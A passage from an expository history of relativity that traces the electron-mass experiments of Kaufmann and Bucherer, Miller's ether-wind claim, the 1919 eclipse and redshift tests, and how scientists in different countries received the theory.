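Together these assumptions imply that moving clocks run slow. Imagine a clock in which a flash of light bounces between two parallel mirrors, a distance *L* apart. If the clock is at rest, the flash crosses in a time *L*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light. If the clock flies past you at speed *v*, in a direction parallel to the mirrors, you see the flash follow a longer, slanting path. During a crossing that takes a time *t*, the clock moves a distance *vt* and the flash travels *ct*, so by Pythagoras's theorem

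(*ct*)² = (*vt*)² + *L*².

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*L*/*c*) × 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

Each tick therefore takes longer by the factor 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). The same factor appears throughout the theory. A moving object is shorter by this factor along its direction of motion, and a body becomes harder to accelerate as it approaches the speed of light, which it can never reach. Two events that are simultaneous for one observer may happen at different times for another. At ordinary speeds these effects are tiny. Even for the Earth, which circles the Sun at 30 kilometres a second, the factor exceeds 1 by only five parts in a billion.

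### Why Lorentz predicted the same results

If light travels through an ether, the Earth's motion should create an ether wind, which would slow light in some directions more than others. Michelson and Morley looked for this wind in 1887 by splitting a beam of light, sending the halves along two perpendicular arms and recombining them to form a pattern of bright and dark bands. As the apparatus turned, the pattern should have shifted by several tenths of a band, but any shift was far smaller. *Lorentz, Poincaré, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity* (Giacomini, 2025) also describes an electrical test from 1903. Frederick Trouton and Henry Noble hung a charged capacitor from a fine wire and expected its motion through the ether to make it turn, but they detected no rotation.

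Lorentz kept the ether and explained why nobody could detect the wind. He proposed that matter contracts along its direction of motion through the ether, by just enough to hide the effect on light. The contraction would shorten the whole Earth by only about 6 centimetres. He also introduced a "local time" that varied from place to place in a moving system, and by 1904 he had extended his equations to any speed below that of light.

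The two men interpreted these equations differently. Lorentz believed that a body at rest in the ether was truly at rest, and that motion through the ether altered the forces that hold matter together. Einstein needed no ether, and derived the contraction from his two assumptions about observers and light. But the two theories made all the same empirical predictions, as Janssen and Mecklenburg (2004) point out in *Electromagnetic Models of the Electron*. So no experiment could favour Einstein over Lorentz, although one could count against both.

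### Three models of the electron

The test used electrons, which J. J. Thomson had discovered in 1897. A charged body is harder to accelerate than an uncharged one, because changing its speed also changes the electric and magnetic fields around it. The charge therefore acts like extra mass, which grows with speed. By 1900 some physicists hoped that all of an electron's mass came from its fields.

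Max Abraham built a theory on this hope. In it, the electron was a rigid sphere that kept its shape at every speed, and its mass was entirely electromagnetic. Janssen and Mecklenburg describe his model as part of a revolutionary attempt to replace Newton's mechanics with electromagnetism as the foundation of physics, so his theory, like relativity, was a radical proposal.

Lorentz's electron was a sphere at rest but flattened along its direction of motion, as his explanation of the missing ether wind required. Abraham objected that the parts of such an electron repel one another, so it would fly apart unless some non-electrical force held it together. Henri Poincaré later proposed that the ether provides this force by pressing on the electron. Alfred Bucherer and the French physicist Paul Langevin independently proposed a third model, in which the electron flattens but also widens, so its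 volume stays the same.

Each model predicted how the electron's transverse mass would grow. Transverse mass is a moving electron's resistance to a sideways push, which is what an experimenter measures by bending its path. Write *β* for the electron's speed as a fraction of the speed of light, *m* for its transverse mass and *m*₀ for its mass at rest. The three predictions, which Weinstein (2012), in *Variation of Mass with Velocity*, sets out in full, are:

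Lorentz-Einstein: *m*/*m*₀ = 1/√(1 − *β*²)

Abraham: *m*/*m*₀ = (3/4*β*²) × [((1 + *β*²)/2*β*) × ln((1 + *β*)/(1 − *β*)) − 1]

Bucherer: *m*/*m*₀ = 1/∛(1 − *β*²)

Einstein derived the Lorentz-Einstein formula without assuming anything about the electron's shape. He started from how a slow electron responds to a force, then used his two assumptions to work out how the same electron would behave for an observer who sees it moving fast.

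At half the speed of light, *β*² is 0.25. The Lorentz-Einstein formula gives 1/√0.75, or 1.15, and Bucherer's gives 1/∛0.75, or 1.10. In Abraham's formula the first bracket is 3 and the logarithm is ln 3, or 1.099, so the result is 3 × (1.25 × 1.099 − 1), or 1.12. The table gives the results for four speeds.

| Speed (fraction of light's) | Lorentz-Einstein | Abraham | Bucherer |
|---|---|---|---|
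| 0.3 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| 0.7 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 1.82 | 1.74 |

Physicists could then use vacuum tubes to produce cathode rays, which are streams of electrons, at up to about 0.3 of the speed of light. The Lorentz-Einstein and Abraham predictions differ by only about one per cent at that speed. They differ by about a quarter at 0.9 of the speed of light, which some electrons from radium reach.

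### Kaufmann's experiments

Walter Kaufmann began measuring the electrons from radium before Einstein published anything on relativity. Kaufmann (1901), in *The magnetic and electrical deflectability of the Bequerel rays*, asked whether the electron's mass was "real" or only "apparent" (electromagnetic). He placed a speck of radium salt in an evacuated flask and let its electrons pass through a small hole to a photographic plate, which he exposed for four days. On the way, they crossed an electric field and a magnetic field that pointed in the same direction. The electric field pushed them along that direction, and the magnetic field at right angles to it. Because the electrons had many different speeds, they left a curved line on the plate instead of a dot.

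Each point on the curve gave both a speed and a mass. Let *y* be the electric deflection, *z* the magnetic deflection, *E* and *B* the strengths of the two fields and *e* the electron's charge. For small deflections, *y* is proportional to *eE*/*mv*² and *z* to *eB*/*mv*. Combining them, and leaving out constants that depend on the size of the apparatus, gives

*v* = (*z*/*y*) × (*E*/*B*)

*m*/*e* = (*y*/*z*²) × (*B*²/*E*).

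Physicists took the charge to be the same at every speed, so a change in *m*/*e* meant a change in mass.

Kaufmann's first results showed that faster electrons had more mass, but Abraham pointed out that Kaufmann had used a formula for resistance to a forward push, not a sideways one. Kaufmann had also made an error in calculating the curve. After correcting his analysis and taking new measurements, he announced in 1902 that Abraham's formula fitted exactly and that the electron's mass was "of purely electromagnetic nature". This was premature, because Lorentz showed in 1904 that his own formula fitted the measurements too, and Poincaré (1905) noted that all three models did.

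Kaufmann therefore built a more precise version of the experiment and published the results in 1905 and 1906. According to *Heuristics versus Norms* (Potters, 2019), he was the first physicist to discuss Einstein's paper in print. He recognised that Einstein's and Lorentz's theories gave the same equations for the electron, and explained how their basic ideas differed. His measurements agreed with both Abraham's formula and Bucherer's, but he could not decide between them. He concluded that the results counted against Lorentz and Einstein, and that the attempt to base physics on the principle of relativity had failed.

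### How physicists responded

In March 1906 Lorentz wrote to Poincaré that he would have to abandon the flattened electron, and that he was "at the end of my Latin", a French expression for having run out of ideas. Poincaré also thought the principle of relativity might be wrong, but wanted another experimenter to repeat the measurements before concluding that it was.

Planck discussed Kaufmann's results at a scientific congress in Stuttgart on 19 September 1906. He had recalculated nine of Kaufmann's points by a different method and found nothing seriously wrong with the analysis. Kaufmann replied that neither Abraham's theory nor Lorentz's matched the data perfectly, but that Lorentz's was too far off for observational error to explain. According to Weinstein, Planck answered that smaller deviations were not enough to make Abraham's theory preferable. Bucherer, who was also present, admitted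 that no existing theory satisfied him, including his own.

Planck had some reason to suspect the apparatus. He calculated from Kaufmann's data that some electrons would have moved faster than light, which was impossible under both Abraham's theory and Einstein's. An error in the strength of the electric field could have caused this. By the equations above, overestimating *E* by 5 per cent makes every speed 5 per cent too high and every mass about 5 per cent too low. If the Lorentz-Einstein formula is true, an electron moving at 0.9 of the speed of light has 2.29 times its rest mass, but an experimenter making this error would find a speed of 0.945 and a mass of 2.18. At 0.945, the Lorentz-Einstein formula predicts 3.06 and Abraham's predicts 2.16, so the measurement would fit Abraham's formula almost exactly.

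Kaufmann may not have made this mistake. Planck suspected that the radium's rays had ionised the gas left in the flask and so disturbed the electric field, but Kaufmann calculated that the disturbance was negligible. Planck reported this to Einstein in a postcard of 9 November 1907.

In a long review of relativity published in December 1907, Einstein printed Kaufmann's curve beside the relativistic prediction. He wrote that, given the difficulty of the experiment, one might call the agreement satisfactory, but that the deviations "are systematic and considerably beyond the limits of error" (Einstein Papers Project translation). He added that only a more varied set of observations could show whether Kaufmann had overlooked a source of error or the foundations of relativity were false.

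Einstein also admitted that Abraham's and Bucherer's theories fitted the data significantly better than his own. But he thought they were probably wrong, because no theory covering a wider range of phenomena supported their assumptions about the moving electron. Earlier that year he had explained to the physicist Paul Ehrenfest why relativity was different. Ehrenfest had taken it for a restatement of Lorentz's theory of a deformable electron. Einstein replied that relativity was a general principle connecting other laws, much as the second law of thermodynamics does, and not a model of the electron.

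### Bucherer's experiment and the dispute that followed

In 1908 Bucherer made new measurements with a method that fixed the electrons' speed more directly. He placed a speck of radium between two circular plates a quarter of a millimetre apart, and set the magnetic field at right angles to the electric field between them. The fields pushed the electrons in opposite directions. For an electron moving at right angles to the magnetic field, the pushes cancel if

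*v* = *E*/*B*.

The device filtered electrons by speed, because those that were too slow or too fast hit a plate. With about 500 volts across the gap, the electric field *E* was 2 million volts per metre, and the magnetic field *B* was 0.014 tesla. Dividing *E* by *B* gives a speed of about 143,000 kilometres a second, or 0.48 of the speed of light. The filter let through faster electrons in directions closer to that of the magnetic field. After the electrons left the plates, only the magnetic field bent their paths, and a photographic film recorded by how much.

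Bucherer then used each formula to calculate the charge-to-mass ratio of an electron at rest from his measurements. The correct formula should give the same ratio at every speed. If the Lorentz-Einstein formula is correct, Abraham's will give a ratio that is about one per cent too low at 0.3 of the speed of light and more than 7 per cent too low at 0.7. Bucherer found a nearly constant ratio with the Lorentz-Einstein formula and a clear drift with Abraham's.

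In a letter to Einstein, Bucherer (1908) called the proof "absolutely irrefutable". He said the result had surprised him because he had still trusted Kaufmann's measurements when he began. The result also refuted his own model. This makes it less likely that he saw what he wanted to see, although he had been losing faith in that model since the Stuttgart meeting.

Adolf Bestelmeyer, who had measured electrons with crossed fields in 1907, was less convinced. In *Bemerkungen zu der Abhandlung Hrn. A. H. Bucherers* (1909), he objected that Bucherer went too far in claiming to have proved the relativity principle. He argued that electrons the filter should have stopped might have reached the film, and that a single experiment cannot establish an important law. The two men argued in print until 1910.

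Physicists had not even agreed on the charge-to-mass ratio of slow electrons, which they needed for comparison. Einstein used a value of 1.878 × 10⁷, in the units of the time, for his graph of 1907. Bucherer mentioned a precise new measurement of 1.78 × 10⁷ in a letter included in the Einstein Papers Project, and the modern figure is 1.76 × 10⁷. Einstein's value was nearly 7 per cent too high, a larger error than the 3 per cent difference between the Lorentz-Einstein and Abraham formulas at half the speed of light.

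Better evidence came from several directions:

- In 1914 Günther Neumann improved Bucherer's apparatus to meet Bestelmeyer's criticisms, and confirmed the Lorentz-Einstein formula between 0.4 and 0.7 of the speed of light.
- In 1915 Charles-Eugène Guye and Charles Lavanchy confirmed it with cathode rays at up to half the speed of light.
- In 1917 Karl Glitscher tested it without deflecting any electrons. Some lines in hydrogen's spectrum are really pairs of lines very close together, and Arnold Sommerfeld had explained the gap by the growth of the electron's mass as it circles the nucleus. Abraham's formula gave a gap only about four-fifths as wide, which did not match the spectrum.

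Lorentz wrote in 1915 that the only objection to the deformable electron and the principle of relativity had probably been removed. The Einstein Papers Project's editorial essay *Theory of Relativity* likewise says that it took almost a decade to obtain generally accepted data.

Bucherer's proof of the Lorentz-Einstein formula was little more secure than Kaufmann's refutation, although Bucherer's conclusion was correct. In 1938 C. T. Zahn and A. A. Spees re-examined the method that Bucherer and Neumann had used, and argued that it could show that mass increases with speed but could not decide between the competing formulas. The Lorentz-Einstein formula had strong support by 1917, mainly because different methods agreed, but the first deflection experiment precise enough to settle the matter came in 1940, 35 years after Einstein's paper. Marguerite Rogers and her colleagues used a much better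 instrument and found agreement with the formula to within one per cent.

Brush suggests that the disputed measurements mattered little to the acceptance of Einstein's theory because Lorentz's theory made the same prediction.

### Dayton Miller's ether wind

Another experiment seemed to contradict special relativity in the 1920s, when most physicists already accepted the theory. Dayton Miller, an American physicist who had once worked with Morley, repeated the Michelson-Morley experiment on Mount Wilson in California with a larger instrument. In December 1925, as president of the American Physical Society, he announced that he had found an ether wind of about 10 kilometres a second. His final series of observations included more than 100,000 readings.

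The shift in the bands depends on the square of the wind's speed, so a wind of 10 kilometres a second produces a ninth of the shift that the Earth's full orbital speed would. In Miller's instrument, this was about a tenth of the width of a band. Miller argued that the Earth drags most of the ether along with it, which would explain why the wind was so weak and why experimenters in basement laboratories had missed it.

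Einstein said publicly that relativity would fail if other experimenters confirmed Miller's result. In private he did not take the result seriously and blamed temperature differences in the apparatus. Roy Kennedy in 1926 and Georg Joos in 1930 used more sensitive or better-protected instruments and found no ether wind. Joos put the upper limit on its speed at about 1.5 kilometres a second.

Miller defended his result until he died in 1941, and nobody explained it in detail during his lifetime. In 1955 Robert Shankland and three colleagues went through his records and attributed the effect to chance variation and uneven temperatures in the hut. In 2006 the physicist Thomas Roberts showed that the readings contained no statistically significant signal. The bands had drifted steadily while the instrument turned, and Miller's averaging method had made this drift look like the regular variation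 that a wind would cause. Physicists were right to discount the result long before anyone could explain it, because better instruments had failed to reproduce it.

### Was Einstein's reply sound reasoning or luck?

In 1907 Einstein had no such repetitions. He could not name an error in Kaufmann's experiment, and Planck's suggestion, the best available, seemed to have failed. Einstein was lucky that the measurements turned out to be wrong. But he was reasonable to refuse to treat them as decisive, because they came from one experimenter and one kind of apparatus, and they implied impossible speeds. Kaufmann had also endorsed Abraham's theory once before, on data that could not distinguish between the theories.

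Abraham's theory also fitted the evidence worse than relativity did if one looks beyond the electron measurements. If electrons are rigid, the Earth's motion through the ether should have detectable effects, and experiments since 1887 had found none. Janssen and Mecklenburg explain that a theory could not both make this motion undetectable and reduce all physics to electromagnetism. Abraham chose the second aim and left the failure to detect the motion unexplained. These experiments give support to Einstein's remark about wider theories, which might otherwise sound like a matter of taste. Abraham also aimed for a wide theory, since he hoped to derive all of mechanics from it, but he had not yet done so, whereas the principle of relativity already accounted for several experimental results.

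Einstein's confidence that his rivals were wrong is harder to defend. Suppose, for illustration, that a physicist thought relativity ten times as probable as Abraham's theory before seeing Kaufmann's results, and judged those results five times as likely if Abraham was right than if Einstein was. The odds in favour of relativity would fall from 10:1 to 2:1. The physicist should still have preferred relativity, but should have given Abraham about one chance in three. Einstein called Abraham's chances "rather small", which required more initial confidence in relativity or less trust in Kaufmann. Poincaré's request that the experiment be repeated was the safer response. Lorentz gave up too readily, since the ether experiments supported his hypothesis as much as Einstein's.

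Einstein's position would have become unreasonable if the more varied observations he asked for had gone against him. By 1917 physicists had tested the formula with crossed fields, cathode rays and the spectrum of hydrogen. These methods relied on different auxiliary assumptions, so if all three had favoured Abraham's theory, a single hidden mistake would have been unlikely to account for the results, and Einstein would have had to explain away each one separately.

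## How quickly was relativity accepted, and on what grounds?

Most German theoretical physicists had accepted special relativity by about 1911, several years before experiments on fast electrons clearly supported it. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, completed in November 1915, won acceptance more slowly. Brush compared historians' studies of how scientists in nine countries received the two theories and identified three stages. First, a few leading physicists took up the special theory because its form appealed to them. Their advocacy then drew other physicists into working on it. Finally, British astronomers announced in 1919 that the Sun's gravity bends starlight, and the publicity made physicists everywhere take the general theory seriously.

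### How German physicists came to accept the special theory

Planck was the most important early advocate of relativity. He presented Einstein's paper to the Berlin physics colloquium in the winter of 1905–06 and published his own work on the theory in 1906. He liked the idea of laws that are the same for every observer, because he thought physics should aim at that kind of objectivity. He encouraged his students and colleagues to work on relativity, and as an editor of *Annalen der Physik* he made sure it published any paper on the theory that met the usual standards.

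Other physicists came to relativity through problems of their own. Arnold Sommerfeld, Wilhelm Wien, Max Born and Paul Ehrenfest, some of whom had started as sceptics, hoped it would help with puzzles such as what a rigid electron would be if moving bodies contract.

In 1908 the mathematician Hermann Minkowski gave the theory a new form in a lecture in Cologne. Observers in relative motion disagree about the time between two events and about the distance between them, but they all get the same value for

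(speed of light × time)² − (distance)².

Suppose a clock flies past you at 0.6 of the speed of light, and someone travelling with it measures four seconds between ticks. For that person, successive ticks happen in the same place, so the square of the time between them minus the square of the distance, in light-seconds, is 4² − 0² = 16. For you, the clock runs slow by a factor of 1.25, so the ticks are five seconds apart, and the clock moves three light-seconds between them. The same calculation gives 5² − 3², which is also 16. Minkowski treated this quantity as a kind of distance in a four-dimensional space-time.

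*Voigt transformations in retrospect* (2016) reports that the number of papers on relativity rose from 32 in 1908 to 95 in 1910 as Minkowski's lecture became known, and that mathematicians liked it more than physicists did. *What is missing from Minkowski's "Raum und Zeit" lecture* (2008) explains that many physicists could not use his notation until Sommerfeld, Max Laue and others translated it.

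In 1911 Sommerfeld was due to speak about relativity at the Solvay Congress, a meeting of leading physicists in Brussels. He spoke about quanta instead, because he considered relativity well established and quanta more controversial. Laue published the first full textbook on relativity the same year. *The reception of relativity in the Netherlands* (van Besouw and van Dongen, 2013) describes Einstein's interpretation of electrodynamics as more or less the leading one among German theorists by 1911.

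Laue admitted in his textbook that relativity's experimental basis was still inadequate. But accepting the theory was fairly reasonable, because it shared its equations with Lorentz's theory, and more than twenty years of failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion through the ether supported both. German theorists who preferred Einstein's version chose the simpler explanation of equations they already had good reason to trust.

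### Slower acceptance in other countries

Physicists accepted relativity more slowly where they already had a good theory of their own. In the Netherlands, Lorentz's theory dominated until Ehrenfest took up a chair at Leiden in 1912 and argued for Einstein's. Lorentz continued to prefer his own, although Leiden soon became a centre of research on general relativity.

Ebenezer Cunningham introduced special relativity to Britain in 1907, but he thought it was compatible with an ether. The historian Andrew Warwick, whose work Brush discusses, found that Cambridge physicists used the equations routinely but saw Einstein's paper as a minor philosophical comment on an ether theory they already held. Warwick thinks special relativity became part of ordinary British physics only after 1925, because quantum mechanics required it.

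The physical chemists G. N. Lewis and Richard Tolman introduced the theory to the United States in 1909 and stressed its experimental side. In France, Paul Langevin lectured on it from about 1910, but Brush reports that most French physicists ignored or rejected it until the 1950s. Russian physicists took an interest early, partly because they admired German physics.

Brush also counted the scientists, mathematicians and textbook authors whose views appear in a collection of national studies. Of 191 people, 137 supported relativity and 54 opposed it. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 27 to 2 in Poland and by 15 to 11 in Germany, but in France opponents led by 11 to 7. These figures are a poor guide to national opinion, because the historians used different methods and wrote mainly about people who had spoken out. Germany had many vocal opponents even though its theorists had been the first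 to accept the special theory. Only seven of the 137 supporters are recorded as having initially rejected the theory. Others may have had doubts they never published, but the figure gives little support to the idea that experts usually reject a correct theory at first.

### What general relativity predicted

Einstein's general theory had fewer supporters at first. Planck and Laue had championed the special theory but were not persuaded by the general one, and Einstein complained to Sommerfeld that none of his peers had yet seen how deep and necessary his approach was. In *General relativity and the growth of a sub-discipline "gravitation"*, Goenner (2016) gives his impression that nearly all the physicists who worked on the general theory during the First World War belonged to a small network around Einstein.

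General relativity describes gravity as a curvature of space-time. Einstein began from the fact that a person in a closed, accelerating cabin feels pressed to the floor, just as if the cabin were standing on the Earth. The theory made three predictions that differed from Newton's, and Einstein stressed that it contained no number he could adjust to make them fit the observations.

One concerned the unexplained part of Mercury's motion. On each trip round the Sun, the planet's closest point should advance by an extra

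6π*GM* / [*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)] radians,

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, *a* Mercury's average distance from the Sun and *e* a measure of how far its orbit departs from a circle. This comes to 0.1035 seconds of arc. Mercury makes 415 trips in a century, so the total is 43 seconds. According to Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors*, observation at the time required 45 seconds, give or take 5.

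Einstein also predicted that gravity bends light. If a beam of light crosses an accelerating cabin, the floor rises towards it, so to a passenger the beam seems to curve downwards. If gravity has the same effects as acceleration, it must bend light too. From this argument Einstein calculated in 1911 that a ray grazing the Sun would bend by 0.87 seconds of arc. Newton's theory gives the same figure if light has weight. In 1915 he realised that the curvature of space adds an equal amount, which makes the total

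4*GM* / *c*²*R* = 1.75 seconds of arc,

where *R* is the Sun's radius. He was fortunate that nobody had tested the smaller figure. As Will (2014), in *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light*, recounts, German and American astronomers travelled to the Crimea to do so during the eclipse of August 1914, but the outbreak of war and bad weather stopped them. With good photographs they would have found about twice the bending that Einstein then expected.

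The third prediction was that light leaving the Sun shifts towards the red end of the spectrum, because it loses energy as it climbs out of the Sun's gravity. Its wavelength should grow by a fraction *GM*/*c*²*R*, or about two parts in a million. The shift would be the same if the Sun were moving away from us at 0.6 kilometres a second.

### The eclipse of 1919

To measure the bending, astronomers photograph the stars around the Sun during a total eclipse, then compare their positions with those in photographs of the same stars taken at night. Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, saw that the eclipse of 29 May 1919 would be unusually suitable because the Sun would be in front of a cluster of bright stars. Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson took two telescopes to Sobral in Brazil. Eddington and a clockmaker, Edwin Cottingham, took one to Principe, an island off West Africa, where cloud left them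 only two usable plates with about five stars on each. At Sobral, the telescope with a 4-inch lens gave seven good plates, but the other, an astrographic telescope, lost focus during the eclipse.

The table gives the results for a ray grazing the Sun, in seconds of arc, with standard deviations.

| Source | Bending |
|---|---|
| Einstein's prediction | 1.75 |
| "Newtonian" prediction | 0.87 |
| Sobral, 4-inch telescope | 1.98 ± 0.18 |
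| Principe | 1.61 ± 0.45 |
| Sobral, astrographic telescope | 0.93 or 1.52 (no error given) |

The 4-inch result is 1.3 standard deviations above Einstein's prediction and more than six above the Newtonian one. The Principe result fits Einstein's value well but is too imprecise to rule out the Newtonian value on its own. The main figure from the astrographic plates, 0.93, seemed to favour Newton, and the astronomers discarded it.

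In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that there was no good reason to discard these Sobral plates while keeping the poor ones from Principe, and suggested that Eddington's enthusiasm for relativity had biased the result. Later books presented this as cheating. Kennefick (2007), in *Not Only Because of Theory*, uses letters and worksheets to show that Dyson almost certainly made the decision to discard the plates, and that Eddington took no part in analysing the Sobral plates. Dyson had been sceptical of relativity and said afterwards that the result was contrary to his expectations. When Dyson proposed averaging the results from the two Sobral telescopes, which gave a figure close to Einstein's, Eddington objected "particularly because it makes the mean come so near the truth".

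Dyson also had a technical reason to distrust the astrographic plates. If a telescope's magnification changes between two photographs, the stars spread apart on the plate, which can look like bending. The Greenwich measurements tied the two effects together. In turns of the measuring screw,

bending = 0.0435 − 0.243 × change of scale.

The team estimated the change of scale at 0.082, which makes the bending 0.024 turns, or 0.93 seconds of arc. But the atmosphere and the Earth's motion could account for a change of only 0.020. If nothing else altered the scale, the bending was 0.039 turns, or 1.52 seconds. The plates therefore agreed with Newton only if the telescope's magnification had changed a great deal during the eclipse, as *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019) also points out. Plates from a telescope that had changed that much would hardly be reliable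 evidence.

In 1979 astronomers at the Royal Greenwich Observatory published new measurements of the surviving Sobral plates. The astrographic plates gave 1.55 ± 0.34 seconds, and the 4-inch plates gave 1.90 ± 0.11. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody also found a mistake in Earman and Glymour's 1980 criticism. Earman and Glymour had treated the Sobral astrographic and Principe results as equally precise because they compared the spread among the Sobral plates, 0.48 seconds, with the total uncertainty at Principe, 0.45. The spread at Principe was only 0.22. All the standard ways to combine the three sets of data give a value slightly above Einstein's, not one halfway between his and Newton's.

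Most astronomers still wanted the measurement repeated. William Campbell and Heber Curtis of the Lick Observatory in California had found no bending of starlight on photographic plates from the eclipses of 1900 and 1918, and reported this in London in July 1919. Curtis disliked relativity. According to the historian Jeffrey Crelinsten, one of his 1918 plates agreed very well with Einstein's prediction, but he averaged it with another that showed no bending and concluded that Einstein was wrong.

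In 1922 Campbell and Robert Trumpler photographed an eclipse in Australia and obtained 1.72 arcseconds, give or take 0.11, for the deflection of starlight. Two other teams there reported values between 1.2 and 2.3. Until then, Dyson had worried that some hidden error had spoiled the 1919 results.

Later eclipses did not improve the accuracy much. *Shadow in the Galactic Center* (2025) reports that Erwin Freundlich, who had once worked for Einstein, measured about 2.2 seconds of arc at the 1929 eclipse in Sumatra. His team at Potsdam announced that this was incompatible with the theory, and he was still defending the result in 1952, according to *Einstein and the Solar Eclipses* (2026). Other astronomers were right not to give up relativity over it. The stars in 1929 lay very unevenly around the Sun, which made the bending harder to separate from a change of scale, and radio astronomers have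 since confirmed Einstein's value to within a few hundredths of a per cent.

### The missing redshift

When the eclipse expeditions sailed in 1919, the evidence on the redshift was against Einstein. Charles St. John, at the Mount Wilson Observatory in California, had looked for it in 1917 and found nothing, and John Evershed, at Kodaikanal in India, also thought the evidence was unfavourable. In December 1918 Eddington told the mathematician Hermann Weyl that their findings were "rather a severe blow" to people attracted by relativity.

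Gas rising and sinking near the Sun's surface also shifts spectral lines, by amounts similar to the gravitational redshift Einstein predicted. *Solar physics at the Kodaikanal Observatory* (2009) adds that astronomers had known since 1907 of an unexplained extra redshift at the Sun's edge, and that they had no idea what the pressure in its atmosphere was. Astronomers who saw no gravitational redshift therefore could not rule out that something else was hiding it.

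St. John later changed his mind. In *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967*, Peebles (2016) dates the first reasonable case for the solar redshift to St. John's 1928 paper, whose measurements were generally within 30 per cent of the prediction. Earman and Glymour thought the success of the eclipse test had prompted his reversal. If they were right, his later result was weaker evidence than it looked, because he interpreted uncertain measurements when he already expected the theory to be true.

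The gravitational redshift remained in dispute until 1960, when Robert Pound and Glen Rebka measured the shift in gamma rays travelling up and down a tower at Harvard. James Brault made a much better solar measurement in 1962. Peebles thinks the two measurements together confirmed the prediction to within about 10 per cent.

General relativity therefore seemed to conflict seriously with observation when it was new. In 1922 the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead offered an alternative theory that gave the right values for Mercury and for starlight but predicted no redshift. Anyone who trusted St. John's early observations had reason to consider it. Most physicists who accepted Einstein's theory in the 1920s did so because of the Mercury and starlight tests, and they were fortunate that the redshift test eventually agreed.

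### Which evidence persuaded the experts?

Brush found that in the two or three years after the 1919 eclipse, most physicists who commented on relativity in print gave Mercury's orbit and the bending of light about equal weight. Over the next two decades, experts came to regard Mercury as the stronger evidence, because the measurements were more accurate and the calculation tested a deeper part of the theory. Popular accounts nonetheless often credit the eclipse with converting scientists to relativity.

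American astronomers relied more on the bending of light, because their own colleagues had confirmed it. Few of them understood the theory. *Reception of General Relativity*, a teaching note, quotes a 1923 letter in which Curtis said people asked him almost daily to explain Einstein and he had to "plead ignorance". Crelinsten found that Campbell, St. John and Trumpler came to defend relativity partly to protect the reputation of their own measurements.

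Some philosophers, including Karl Popper, have held that a theory deserves extra credit for predicting something before anyone has observed it. Einstein predicted the bending of light before it was observed, but astronomers had known about Mercury's odd motion for decades. In the technical literature after 1923, Brush found only one physicist, Tolman, who clearly gave the bending extra credit for this reason. The astronomer Donald Menzel made a similar remark in 1929.

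Physicists even had a reason to trust the bending of light less than Mercury's motion as evidence for relativity. Astronomers had tried for more than half a century to explain Mercury's motion with Newton's theory and had found nothing plausible, so a better explanation than Einstein's was unlikely to turn up. Hardly anyone had yet tried to explain the bending of light in another way. It took ten years of attempts before Trumpler could say with confidence, in 1929, that no other theory accounted for the measured values. In Brush's view, predicting the bending in advance helped mainly by attracting publicity and leading astronomers to look for it.

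Brush recognises that the comparison is not a clean test of Popper's view, because the two pieces of evidence also differed in quality. A 1915 letter from Einstein to Sommerfeld complicates the comparison further by suggesting that Einstein had used Mercury's motion to help choose his equations. Physicists who knew this might reasonably have been a little less impressed when the equations gave the right answer, but at the time only Einstein and Sommerfeld knew.

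The national studies give reasons for only 26 of the 137 supporters. Seven cited the theory's mathematics, six the hope of unifying physics and six the Michelson-Morley experiment. Some eminent physicists cared more about the theory's beauty than about any test. Paul Dirac said that even a well-confirmed discrepancy with observation would not make him think the theory was basically wrong. That attitude would have misled him if the theory had been false, since Abraham had been just as attached to the elegance of his rigid electron theory, which was wrong.

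### Age, politics and birth order

Frank Sulloway, a historian of science, tested whether personal background predicted a scientist's view of relativity. He collected data on 308 scientists whose positions before 1930 are on record and gave Brush the correlations below. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The smaller group contains scientists whose views on the special theory are known.

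| Characteristic | Support for special relativity (135 scientists) | Support for special and general relativity (308 scientists) |
|---|---|---|
| Greater age | −0.44 | −0.47 |
| More liberal social attitudes | +0.39 | +0.38 |
| Being a later-born child | +0.30 | +0.19 |
| Being Jewish | +0.13 | +0.22 |

Younger scientists were clearly more likely to support relativity, but age accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in support, and birth order for only 4 per cent in the larger group. These shares are the squares of the correlations. They cannot simply be added together, because the characteristics may overlap. For example, younger scientists may also have been more liberal.

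The sample has the same weakness as Brush's count, since it comes from the same collection of studies and includes only people whose opinions historians recorded. The correlations also don't show that young supporters judged the evidence better, because a scientist who welcomes new ideas in general will accept some correct ones early and some mistaken ones too. Sulloway found that birth order mattered much less after 1915, and suggested that the eclipse results had given scientists of every temperament evidence they could agree on.

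### Who opposed Einstein, and why?

Relativity's opponents had very different reasons, and some were physicists with technical objections. Philipp Lenard, who had won the Nobel Prize in 1905, raised the example of a train that brakes suddenly. According to general relativity, a passenger may regard the train as at rest and attribute the jolt to a gravitational field. Lenard asked what masses produced that field. Einstein replied that the field was a valid solution of his equations for a suitable arrangement of distant masses. Lenard thought this explained the difficulty away. His question about how to interpret the theory was reasonable, but it did not involve any observation that contradicted the theory.

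Other physicists could not imagine light without an ether. Oliver Lodge in Britain believed in the ether partly for religious reasons, and called it "the garment of God". Some philosophers believed that time must be absolute, or that relativity left too little room for metaphysics. Many amateurs thought they had solved the riddles of the universe with principles of their own.

Milena Wazeck describes these groups in *Einsteins Gegner* (2009), a history of the movement against relativity. *On Einstein's Opponents, and Other Crackpots* (van Dongen, 2011) reviews her argument that they fought so bitterly because the theory's success was pushing them aside. Experimental physicists were losing influence over appointments, and amateurs found it harder to publish. In 1921 some of them founded an "Academy of Nations", with its own prizes and honorary degrees, to make the opposition look like a respectable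 international body.

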